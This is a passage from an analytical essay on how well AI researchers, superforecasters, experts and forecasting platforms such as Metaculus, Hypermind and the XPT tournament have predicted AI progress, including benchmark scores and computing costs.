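| Survey | Median for every task | Median for every occupation | Gap |
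|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents had no obvious reason to forecast a later date for occupations than for tasks, let alone one a lifetime later. The two forecasts even moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. A similar gap appeared in forecasts for a single job. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task within 45 years, but put the automation of AI research 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied.

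Grace and colleagues don't know why the date for all occupations is later. Respondents first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and name a job likely to be among the last, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the 2023 instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their review for RAND, where they describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment.

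Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, respondents who had to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. The answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines both sets of answers, and nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate.

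These effects make the headline date hard to score. If machines can do everything by 2050, the researchers' forecast will have been almost exactly right on one question and 66 years too late on the other.

### The 13-year shift

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved from 2061 to 2060. It then moved to 2047 in a little over a year. The 2023 survey included more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on the answers. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is a more likely explanation.

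Surprising news can justify a large revision, but the same news had much less effect on the narrower milestones. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the medians moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. These results could be consistent, because the date when AI can do every task depends on the hardest tasks, and the dates for those might have moved most. Respondents may also have felt after a year of chatbots that AI was generally moving faster, without working out what that meant for each task.

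### Were the respondents following an argument?

AI researchers' survey answers don't look much like the product of a causal argument, even though researchers are the obvious people to ask for argument-driven forecasts.

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing every task better than people, but 2050 for machines solving a long-standing mathematical problem. These dates are an odd pair for anyone who had thought through what "every task" includes, since working on such problems is one of the tasks people do. They don't strictly contradict each other, because different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions and a problem might defeat even a superhuman machine.

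The 2016 milestone forecasts show a similar pattern. At least 18 of the 32 medians lie between 7 and 12 years, for tasks as different as telephone banking, assembling Lego, writing a hit song and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres. Respondents seem to have given "about ten years" as a general answer for tasks that looked difficult but possible.

In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia put high-level machine intelligence 30 years away, while those who had studied in North America put it 74 years away. The two groups differed by less than six months on truck driving, a concrete job that companies were already trying to automate. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the dates researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence, so their disagreement followed background more than these measures of expertise.

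The researchers also disagreed about what drives progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs. On average, respondents thought the falling cost of computing had mattered most, but their answers varied widely, and suspiciously many were 0% or 100%.

The conditions of the survey explain much of this. The 2016 questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and a third of respondents said they had previously thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Some of the others may have had careful arguments, but averaging mixes their forecasts with everyone else's guesses. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

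The survey is therefore better evidence about experts' quick impressions than about argument-driven forecasting. Those impressions were useful for familiar tasks a few years away and very poor for mathematics. The Millennium forecast shouldn't be counted as a failure of argument-driven forecasting, because a respondent with an explicit argument would at least have had to say which step in mathematical research would delay machines until the 2050s.

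## How well did Metaculus and Hypermind forecasters predict AI progress?

The researchers in Grace's surveys answered once, in a few minutes, and nobody scored their answers. On a forecasting platform, people choose which questions to answer, revise their forecasts as news comes in, and get a score when a question resolves. This should encourage more careful forecasts, and the platforms Metaculus and Hypermind have hosted enough AI questions to check whether it does.

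### How the platforms combine forecasts

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people give probabilities for future events and ranges for future quantities. It combines these forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with better records and then "extremises" the result, moving it further from 50%. A crowd's combined forecast can be too close to 50% because each member has only part of the evidence. If ten people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure.

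Hypermind recruits professional forecasters and pays them for accuracy, using a scoring rule that rewards them for reporting the probabilities they believe. On numerical questions, each forecaster submits a probability distribution, and the platform combines these into one. Its interface limited how wide some distributions could be, which made it hard for forecasters to allow for large surprises.

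*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) mentions base rates, trend extrapolation, expert opinion and thinking about possible surprises among the techniques that Hypermind's forecasters use. The Hypermind and Metaculus records both show how well a mixture of methods did, but they only occasionally show why it did well or badly.

### Four audits of Metaculus

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon published an audit of all 259 AI questions on Metaculus. He found 64 that had resolved and had some bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress. For each, he scored the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer could have become obvious.

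Of the 64, 41 were yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But AI questions are rarely independent, and the result depends heavily on whose forecast is used. When Dillon used the 25th-percentile forecast on each question instead of the median, the chance rose to 25%. He concluded there was weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

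The community's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.203, almost exactly what its own probabilities implied. A forecaster who knew only that 11 of the 41 developments would happen, and gave each a 27% chance, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody could have known that number in advance. Still, the community's knowledge of the individual questions did not quite make up for expecting too many developments overall.

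Forecasters were overconfident on the 16 numerical questions but showed no overall bias toward faster or slower progress. Progress was faster than forecast on eight questions and slower on the other eight. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, when about eight should have if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Both of those questions asked how many papers on a topic would appear in a year, which forecasters can predict fairly well by extrapolating the trend.

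The remaining seven questions asked for dates, and six of the events came earlier than the median forecast. This is weak evidence that forecasters generally expected events too late, because 34 other date questions were still open, and questions about events that happen early resolve first. Of the five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then, only two had happened.

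A more critical analysis in March 2023 found that the community had a Brier score of 0.237 on a set of AI questions, and called this performance "near chance". According to the summary in Prieto (2023), *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, it also found that accuracy was worse on questions where forecasters revised their predictions often and the revisions carried little information.

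Metaculus replied in May 2023 that the figure of 0.237 came from a small subset. It scored all its resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no (the match with Dillon's total is a coincidence) and 88 had numerical or date answers. It averaged scores over the time each question was open, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for one month. For the numerical questions, it used the continuous ranked probability score and rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, which made the results roughly comparable with Brier scores.

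| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (64) | Numerical questions (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.207 was close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Metaculus argued that this comparison is misleading, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does worse than 0.207 on average when a question's true probability is between about 30% and 70%. Its researchers also simulated the 64 outcomes assuming the community's average probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. So the data don't show that the community was poorly calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to show that it was well calibrated.

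The baselines are a bigger weakness in the reply. One always assigns 50%, and the other spreads its probability evenly over the permitted range, however implausible the extremes. Beating uninformed guesses like these doesn't show that a crowd would beat formulas that extend recent trends, which outperformed Tetlock's experts. The questions also covered export bans, laws, companies' funding and the popularity of research fields, as well as what AI systems could do.

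The fourth audit covered a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Its 111 questions ran from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto looked at where each true answer fell in the crowd's distribution when the question closed. If a crowd is unbiased and calibrated, the answers should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Over the whole tournament, they were close enough to even that Prieto found no evidence of bias.

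But the overall result combined errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, though this could be due to chance. Prieto doubted that all of these measured AI progress. Several questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

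Accuracy in this tournament was poor by Metaculus's standards. Prieto used a log score on which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Neither the prizes nor larger numbers of forecasters seem to have improved accuracy. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The answer fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, although good calibration would put four times as many answers in the second range as in the first.

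Prieto also scored an earlier series of AI questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters, a mix of leading Metaculus users and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Their knowledge may have helped, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

### Why Dillon found the opposite bias

Dillon's audit gave weak evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI, whereas the benchmark results in Prieto's suggest that they expected too little. Most of the conflict comes from the questions. All of Dillon's yes-or-no questions ran for less than a year, and half of them for 77 days or less. They typically asked whether a particular development would happen in that time, and sometimes it didn't simply because nobody had tried. On one question, a result that met the technical standard would not count unless it was also submitted to a journal.

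A benchmark question usually asks for the best score anyone has reached by a certain date. Many laboratories work on a popular benchmark and only one of them has to succeed, so forecasters who think mainly about the systems they already know will tend to guess too low. On an obscure benchmark the "nobody tried" problem returns, as Dillon also noticed on some of his questions.

Timing also mattered, because Dillon's sample ended in mid-2021, about a year before the largest surprise on a mathematics benchmark. But his evidence was too weak to show that forecasters switched from being too optimistic to too pessimistic. They could easily have made both mistakes at once, expecting too many specific events in the next few months and too little improvement on the main benchmarks over the next few years.

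### Accuracy by horizon and by aggregate

Metaculus's public track record has also allowed users to score forecasts at fixed times before a question resolved. When the site had 46 resolved yes-or-no questions in its artificial intelligence category, the average Brier scores were as follows:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
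| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The Community Prediction did slightly worse on AI a year ahead than always saying 50%, which on its own would suggest that the crowd was useless at that distance. On all topics together, it scored 0.145 a year ahead, over 334 questions. The Metaculus Prediction gives the opposite impression, because it did well on AI at every distance and seemed to do better a year ahead than on the day.

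The apparent improvement is almost certainly an artefact, because each row contains a different set of questions and the lower rows include only those that stayed open for a long time. Across the whole site, long-running questions tended to be about less likely events, which are easier to score well on. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets 0.09 on events with a 10% chance, against 0.25 on events with a 50% chance.

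The samples are also small. The bottom row is a single question, on which the Community Prediction gave about 46% to what happened and the Metaculus Prediction about 92%. Even with 13 questions, changing one 80% forecast from right to wrong would add 0.046 to the average, and changing three would almost close the gap between the two columns. Prieto had more questions and found no sign that accuracy in the tournament fell as the time between closing and resolution grew from under a year to about two years. This is reassuring about the second year, but nobody can tell from these data how well either aggregate forecasts AI five or ten years ahead.

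On the 88 numerical questions in Metaculus's reply, the simple Community Prediction did slightly better than the weighted and extremised version. The community's worst numerical forecasts were already too confident, and extremising made them more so.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021–22

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the best-known forecasts of AI benchmarks. In August 2021 his group asked Hypermind's forecasters to predict the best score that any system would have reached on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. The first answers came in after about ten months:

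| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics contests, with no answers to choose from | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising small images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

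Scores on three of the four benchmarks rose faster than forecast. The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasts were badly overconfident as well as too low. On MATH, forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but the actual score nearly reached 52% in 2022.

Steinhardt had thought those forecasts were bold. The best system scored only 6.9% when the contest began, and he was surprised that the crowd predicted more than 50% by 2025. He points out that the record result, from Google's Minerva model, came out on the day the question resolved. If Google had waited until 1 July, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd would have looked too optimistic for 2022. Its underestimate would still have become clear when the 2023 question resolved, but that would have been a year later, so the result on a single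 resolution date is weak evidence of how well the crowd forecasts.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a poor job. Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions may have hurt them on MMLU, but it doesn't explain their error on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had published his own entries, thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without the limit, and the score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

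Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. His own expectations had been lower than the crowd's, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This is weak evidence, as Steinhardt admitted, because none of those researchers had registered a forecast.

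A commenter on the post suggested that the crowd could have used a better base rate: how quickly scores rise in the first year or so after a benchmark is introduced. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter was writing with hindsight, and one example is not enough for a reference class. But forecasters could have collected more cases in 2021, and these would at least have justified a much wider distribution. On this question, the forecasters' choice of past cases may have hurt them more than any reluctance to reason about causes.

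### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU, with his reasons. The Metaculus crowd's distributions that day were similar, but with slightly higher expected scores. A year later, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was at the 66th percentile. He judged that the crowd had done a little better than he had.

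Hypermind's forecasters did worse, though their questions closed about a month later and they could have read Steinhardt's post. They did well on MATH, where the result fell inside their fairly narrow distribution, but the MMLU result fell far outside it for the second year running. Steinhardt had warned them before the outcome was known that their MMLU forecast was too low, using a modest causal argument. He estimated that a combination of Minerva and Chinchilla, two existing models, should score about 74.2%, while Hypermind's median for the following June was only 72.5%.

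Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check those too. On MATH, he had listed several likely sources of improvement and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. By his count, the gain was 18. Larger models and better step-by-step reasoning contributed roughly as much as he had guessed, but he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data too. He had also overlooked the possibility that the next record-holder might be weaker in some respects. Its developers trained it on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. On MMLU, he correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter most, but slightly underestimated them.

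These checks make Steinhardt's forecasts unusually good evidence for argument-driven forecasting, since he was right mostly for the right reasons. But there were only two forecasts, and the one for MATH would probably have been too low under looser rules. Another method in the same research scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt excluded it because its developers had trained it on data that the rules did not allow.

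In 2022 Steinhardt thought that researchers were even further off than the crowd. In 2023 he ranked himself and Metaculus first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. The XPT's questions were about 2024, however, so he had to use Metaculus's newer forecasts as a stand-in for the actual results. He attributed the researchers' better showing partly to selection, since experts who choose to register forecasts may be better than average, and partly to effort. In 2022 he had judged researchers by opinions he heard in hallway conversations, while the later comparison used formal forecasts with some money attached. This fits the results of the large surveys, where researchers' quick answers about mathematics were very poor.

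Some of the differences had little to do with forecasting method. One person who forecast in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT said they stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before its release. They also suspected that Hypermind had drawn less informed forecasters towards low numbers by plotting the current score next to the question. If so, the platform's design pushed people towards the status quo regardless of their usual method.

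### Evidence from 2026

Much larger audits now exist, though not of AI alone. A team at Tel Aviv University led by Michael Gilead published a study of about one million resolved forecasts in PNAS in 2026. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reported that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the 1,014,122 forecasts came from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold over ten years. Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people had become better at telling which events would happen.

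Technology was one of the exceptions. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events connected with elections. This agrees with Dillon's finding that fewer AI developments happened than the crowd expected. It is consistent with the benchmark results, because technology is a far wider category than AI and most questions about it are about whether a particular event will happen by a deadline. But it is evidence against a general rule that forecasters are too conservative about technology.

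Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues that calibration is too low a standard, since a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. He found that markets usually had better Brier scores than other forecasts, except bookmakers' odds on sport. He also used traders' winnings on unrelated bets as a source of random variation in how much money reached each market, and found that extra money made no difference to accuracy in the short run. Prizes had likewise made no visible difference in Prieto's tournament. For AI questions, finding someone who knows which models already exist may be more useful than paying more people to forecast.

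Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 audits on the Metaculus AI questions that resolved in 2025 and 2026, when progress was much faster. Metaculus's latest published results test how well AI systems forecast, rather than how well forecasters predict AI progress. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

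Sarma and colleagues say that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against. This is about right for long-range questions about AI but too strong for short-range ones, since Metaculus alone had resolved 152 by May 2023. They also note that Metaculus's median forecast for AGI has moved from about 50 years away to about five. Whenever AGI arrives, at least one of those medians will have been wrong by many years. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus describes its question on AGI's arrival as one of its most cited. The audits give readers little help in deciding how far to trust the AGI forecast, because they mostly cover forecasts made less than two years ahead.

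## Who came closer on the AI questions of the 2022 tournament?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts came closer than superforecasters on all four AI benchmark questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. The XPT put the same questions to both groups at the same time and kept their answers separate. Metaculus and Hypermind combine the forecasts of whoever chooses to take part, so it is hard to tell from their records which kind of forecaster did well.

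### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these two numbers, but the tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, lists the 80 experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 generalists who study long-run risks, and 33 in biology, nuclear weapons and climate. Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risks, also notes that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

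The organisers recruited the superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. Some had earned the label in the original tournament, and others had been top performers in the company's later tournaments. The organisers recruited the experts through existential-risk organisations, university departments, research laboratories, blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and two analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

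Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Participants gave their final forecasts in the fourth stage.

That paper counts 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172, probably because the institute treats each date as a separate question. For example, one question about the cost of the largest AI experiment required forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050.

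The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, payable after those dates. Outcomes in 2100 would come too late to decide prizes, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also paid bonuses for written reasons that persuaded others. Reciprocal scoring could discourage an unusual but correct view about extinction. This matters less for the benchmark questions, where participants could expect payment for being right.

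### The benchmark questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis in September 2025.

On numerical questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The researchers could use these to calculate the probability a forecast had given to the outcome. For a benchmark, that probability is almost certainly the chance of a score *at least* as high as the one reached, since any exact score has a probability close to zero. On the Olympiad question, participants forecast the year an AI would first win gold, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

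The last two columns of the table convert the benchmark figures into percentiles. If a group gave a 25% chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, that score was at the 75th percentile of its forecast.

| Question | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Percentile of result, experts | Percentile of result, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 79th | 91st |
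| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 75th | 93rd |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 57th | 80th |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | – | – |
| Average of the four | 24.6% | 9.7% | – | – |

Both groups' median forecasts were too low on all three benchmarks, and the superforecasters' were further off each time. Steinhardt had ranked the two groups on MATH and MMLU in *AI forecasting two years in*, and the actual scores confirmed his ranking.

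The averages make the experts look worse than they were. On numerical questions, even a well-calibrated forecaster would average only 50% on this measure, because the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles. The experts' three results, at the 57th, 75th and 79th percentiles, are unremarkable because three independent results would all fall above a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median one time in eight.

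The superforecasters' results are harder to attribute to luck. Three independent results would all land at or above a calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile less than 1% of the time. The true chance is higher because these three weren't independent, since one advance in language models could raise all of the scores. Still, the superforecasters' distributions on MATH and MMLU were probably too low or too narrow.

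Both groups' forecasts for the Olympiad were far off, though the experts assigned a gold medal by that date 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

### Spending and the price of computing

Forecasters in the tournament also predicted how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the median superforecaster's prediction as $35 million and the median expert's as $60 million or slightly more.

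Rough estimates in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $60 million. The superforecasters had forecast less than that, and because the question was about the most expensive experiment so far, the answer could only rise. Their forecast had therefore failed more than a year before the question closed. The experts' forecast was higher, but any larger training run in the rest of 2023 or in 2024 would have exceeded it too.

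The teams explained their low spending forecasts by writing that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that companies couldn't keep up the current rate of increase for much longer, and that large firms were cutting costs. They also expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset the growth of the models. The first reason is a status-quo forecast, but the others are causal arguments, so neither style of forecasting was solely responsible for the error. The experts appear to have lowered their spending forecasts during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. If so, the debate made the experts' forecasts less accurate, even though they were the better-informed group.

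Participants also forecast how much computing power a dollar would buy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the best estimate of the actual figure in 2023 was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range. The summary compares their forecasts with those of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose 2020 "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's price forecast was also wrong but was bound to end up closer than the superforecasters'. It was still unclear whose spending forecast would be closer. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was far higher than what anyone seemed to be spending in 2023, and could still have been too high.

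Errors like these can greatly change long-range forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median forecasts into Cotra's model, the model's median date for such AI moved from 2050 to 2080 or later. Most of the change came from different assumptions about the price of computing and the growth of spending after 2025. The early results suggest that Cotra's assumption about price was better, though they can't show whether the rest of the model is sound.

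### Why the groups tied overall

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts forecasting in their own fields, and the two groups tied. The experts' result is an average across several subjects, so worse forecasts from other specialists can offset an advantage among the AI researchers. The climate experts, for example, were further off than the superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen and on carbon capture, where both groups expected too much progress.

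Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. These questions show little difference between the two groups, because forecasts of 1% and 3% both earn nearly perfect Brier scores. They also help explain why individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The AI questions also had little weight in the total. Suppose the experts had led by half a standard deviation on each of the four benchmark questions and the groups had been level on the other 34. The experts' average lead over all 38 would have been 0.05 standard deviations, which no reasonable test could detect. The groups could therefore tie over the whole set even if one had a useful lead on AI.

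The tournament could detect large differences in accuracy. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. That is ten times the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament, so any overall difference between superforecasters and experts was small by comparison. Some of the public's shortfall may be due to effort, because the superforecasters and experts had months to research and discuss their answers. But it still shows that accuracy on the questions wasn't only luck.

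### What combining forecasts added

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. On a bell curve, this is a move from the 50th percentile to the 84th.

Taking the median works because individual errors partly cancel. If the right answer is 50 and five people guess 20, 40, 45, 60 and 90, they miss by 19 on average, but their median guess, 45, misses by only 5. The method doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. If the guesses are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, they miss by 20 on average, and so does their median guess, 30.

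The AI benchmarks were closer to the second case. Both groups' medians were too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so any average of the two would also have been too low. Adding superforecasters to a panel of AI experts would have made its median forecast worse on all three.

Across all subjects, though, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups. Someone who needed forecasts on a wide range of topics in 2022 would have done better to combine many forecasts from either kind of forecaster than to rely on one person of the more accurate kind.

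### How much four benchmarks can show

The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters', multiplied across the four benchmark questions, is about 65. If the questions had been about four independent yes-or-no events, someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now trust the experts about 65 times as much. The real figure is much lower, for two reasons.

The four questions overlap. Progress in language models drove all four results, so one good guess about language models would have made a forecaster more accurate on every question.

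The other problem is that the benchmark probabilities favour whoever guessed high. Someone who expected perfect scores on everything would have put almost 100% on a score "at least this high" and looked better than either group, however much too high the forecast was. A proper score would also penalise forecasts for being too high. The Olympiad question doesn't have this problem, because it was only about whether the medal would come by July 2025. Taken alone, it favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, which is modest evidence. Todd found the same ranking in more recent forecasts, so the ranking probably wasn't a fluke of these four questions.

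The small number of AI experts is another weakness. Although 32 enrolled, only nine answered the tournament's question about the date of advanced AI. If as few answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the group's figures noticeably.

"Expert" was also a loose label. Williams reports that the 14 biorisk experts included eight graduate students and four policy researchers, but only one professor. The AI group did include well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Of the experts as a whole, 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People who work on existential risk had been discussing for years whether larger models would keep getting better. The experts' advantage on the benchmarks might therefore have come from an argument about what drives progress,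 or just from paying closer attention to AI news.

All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This was equally hard on both groups, and it makes the comparison cleaner in one way, because XPT participants had to look more than two years ahead and could not do well by reading the news and revising quickly, as forecasters can on Metaculus. However, superforecasters had earned their reputation in tournaments where questions lasted up to two years and they could keep updating. They might have caught up with the experts soon after ChatGPT appeared, but the tournament could not measure that.

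The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Complaints about the tournament

As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and arrive at forecasts that both groups could accept. In most risk categories the groups didn't agree on forecasts, and several participants blamed the way the tournament ran.

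Much of the criticism was about effort. One participant, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning. The team had about a dozen members, mostly under anonymous usernames, and their notes were often hasty. Another participant would have liked video calls and doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated topics. A third pointed out that by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months and no longer had to post on the forum.

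The 2023 adversarial collaboration addressed some of these complaints by using smaller groups and video calls, but the skeptics still barely changed their views. So a better format might have made the XPT more pleasant and its written reasons more useful, but it probably wouldn't have produced agreement about AI risk.

Experts also dropped out much more often. A commenter on the announcement cited rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would leave about 39 experts across all fields and 72 superforecasters. The commenter suspected that experts who spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for AI catastrophe. The same trait could have led the remaining experts to expect faster progress on benchmarks. In that case, their better forecasts might be weak evidence about AI researchers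 in general, many of whom expected very slow progress in mathematics when Grace's team surveyed them.

A more damaging complaint was that some of the superforecasters weren't really superforecasters. One participant believed the organisers had given them the label without good reason, and said only about a third of their team had joined the discussion. Another recalled people who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and one who expected fewer than 100 more people ever to live.

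Williams's account of the recruitment contradicts the claim about labels, since everyone in the group was supposed to have earned a place through earlier results. The accuracy figures also count against it, because a group full of careless amateurs would not have matched the experts and beaten the public by so much. Absurd answers, however extreme, have little effect on a median, but they could still have lowered the quality of the debate, which may partly explain why so few people changed their minds.

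The wording of the questions is another source of doubt. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic accepted this, but noted that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter. It would matter much less for the benchmark forecasts, where participants were estimating test scores rather than tiny probabilities.

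The Unjournal, which organises open assessments of research, reviewed the tournament's report in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and accompanying evaluations. It later used the AI system Claude to compare the original report with the version that Karger and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. According to Claude's comparison, some of the changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the researchers hadn't adopted several major suggestions, including one for more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal added that the evaluators or Claude could have been mistaken, or that the changes might not have been warranted. More formal inference would have been especially useful for the AI experts' forecasts, because so few of them answered some questions.

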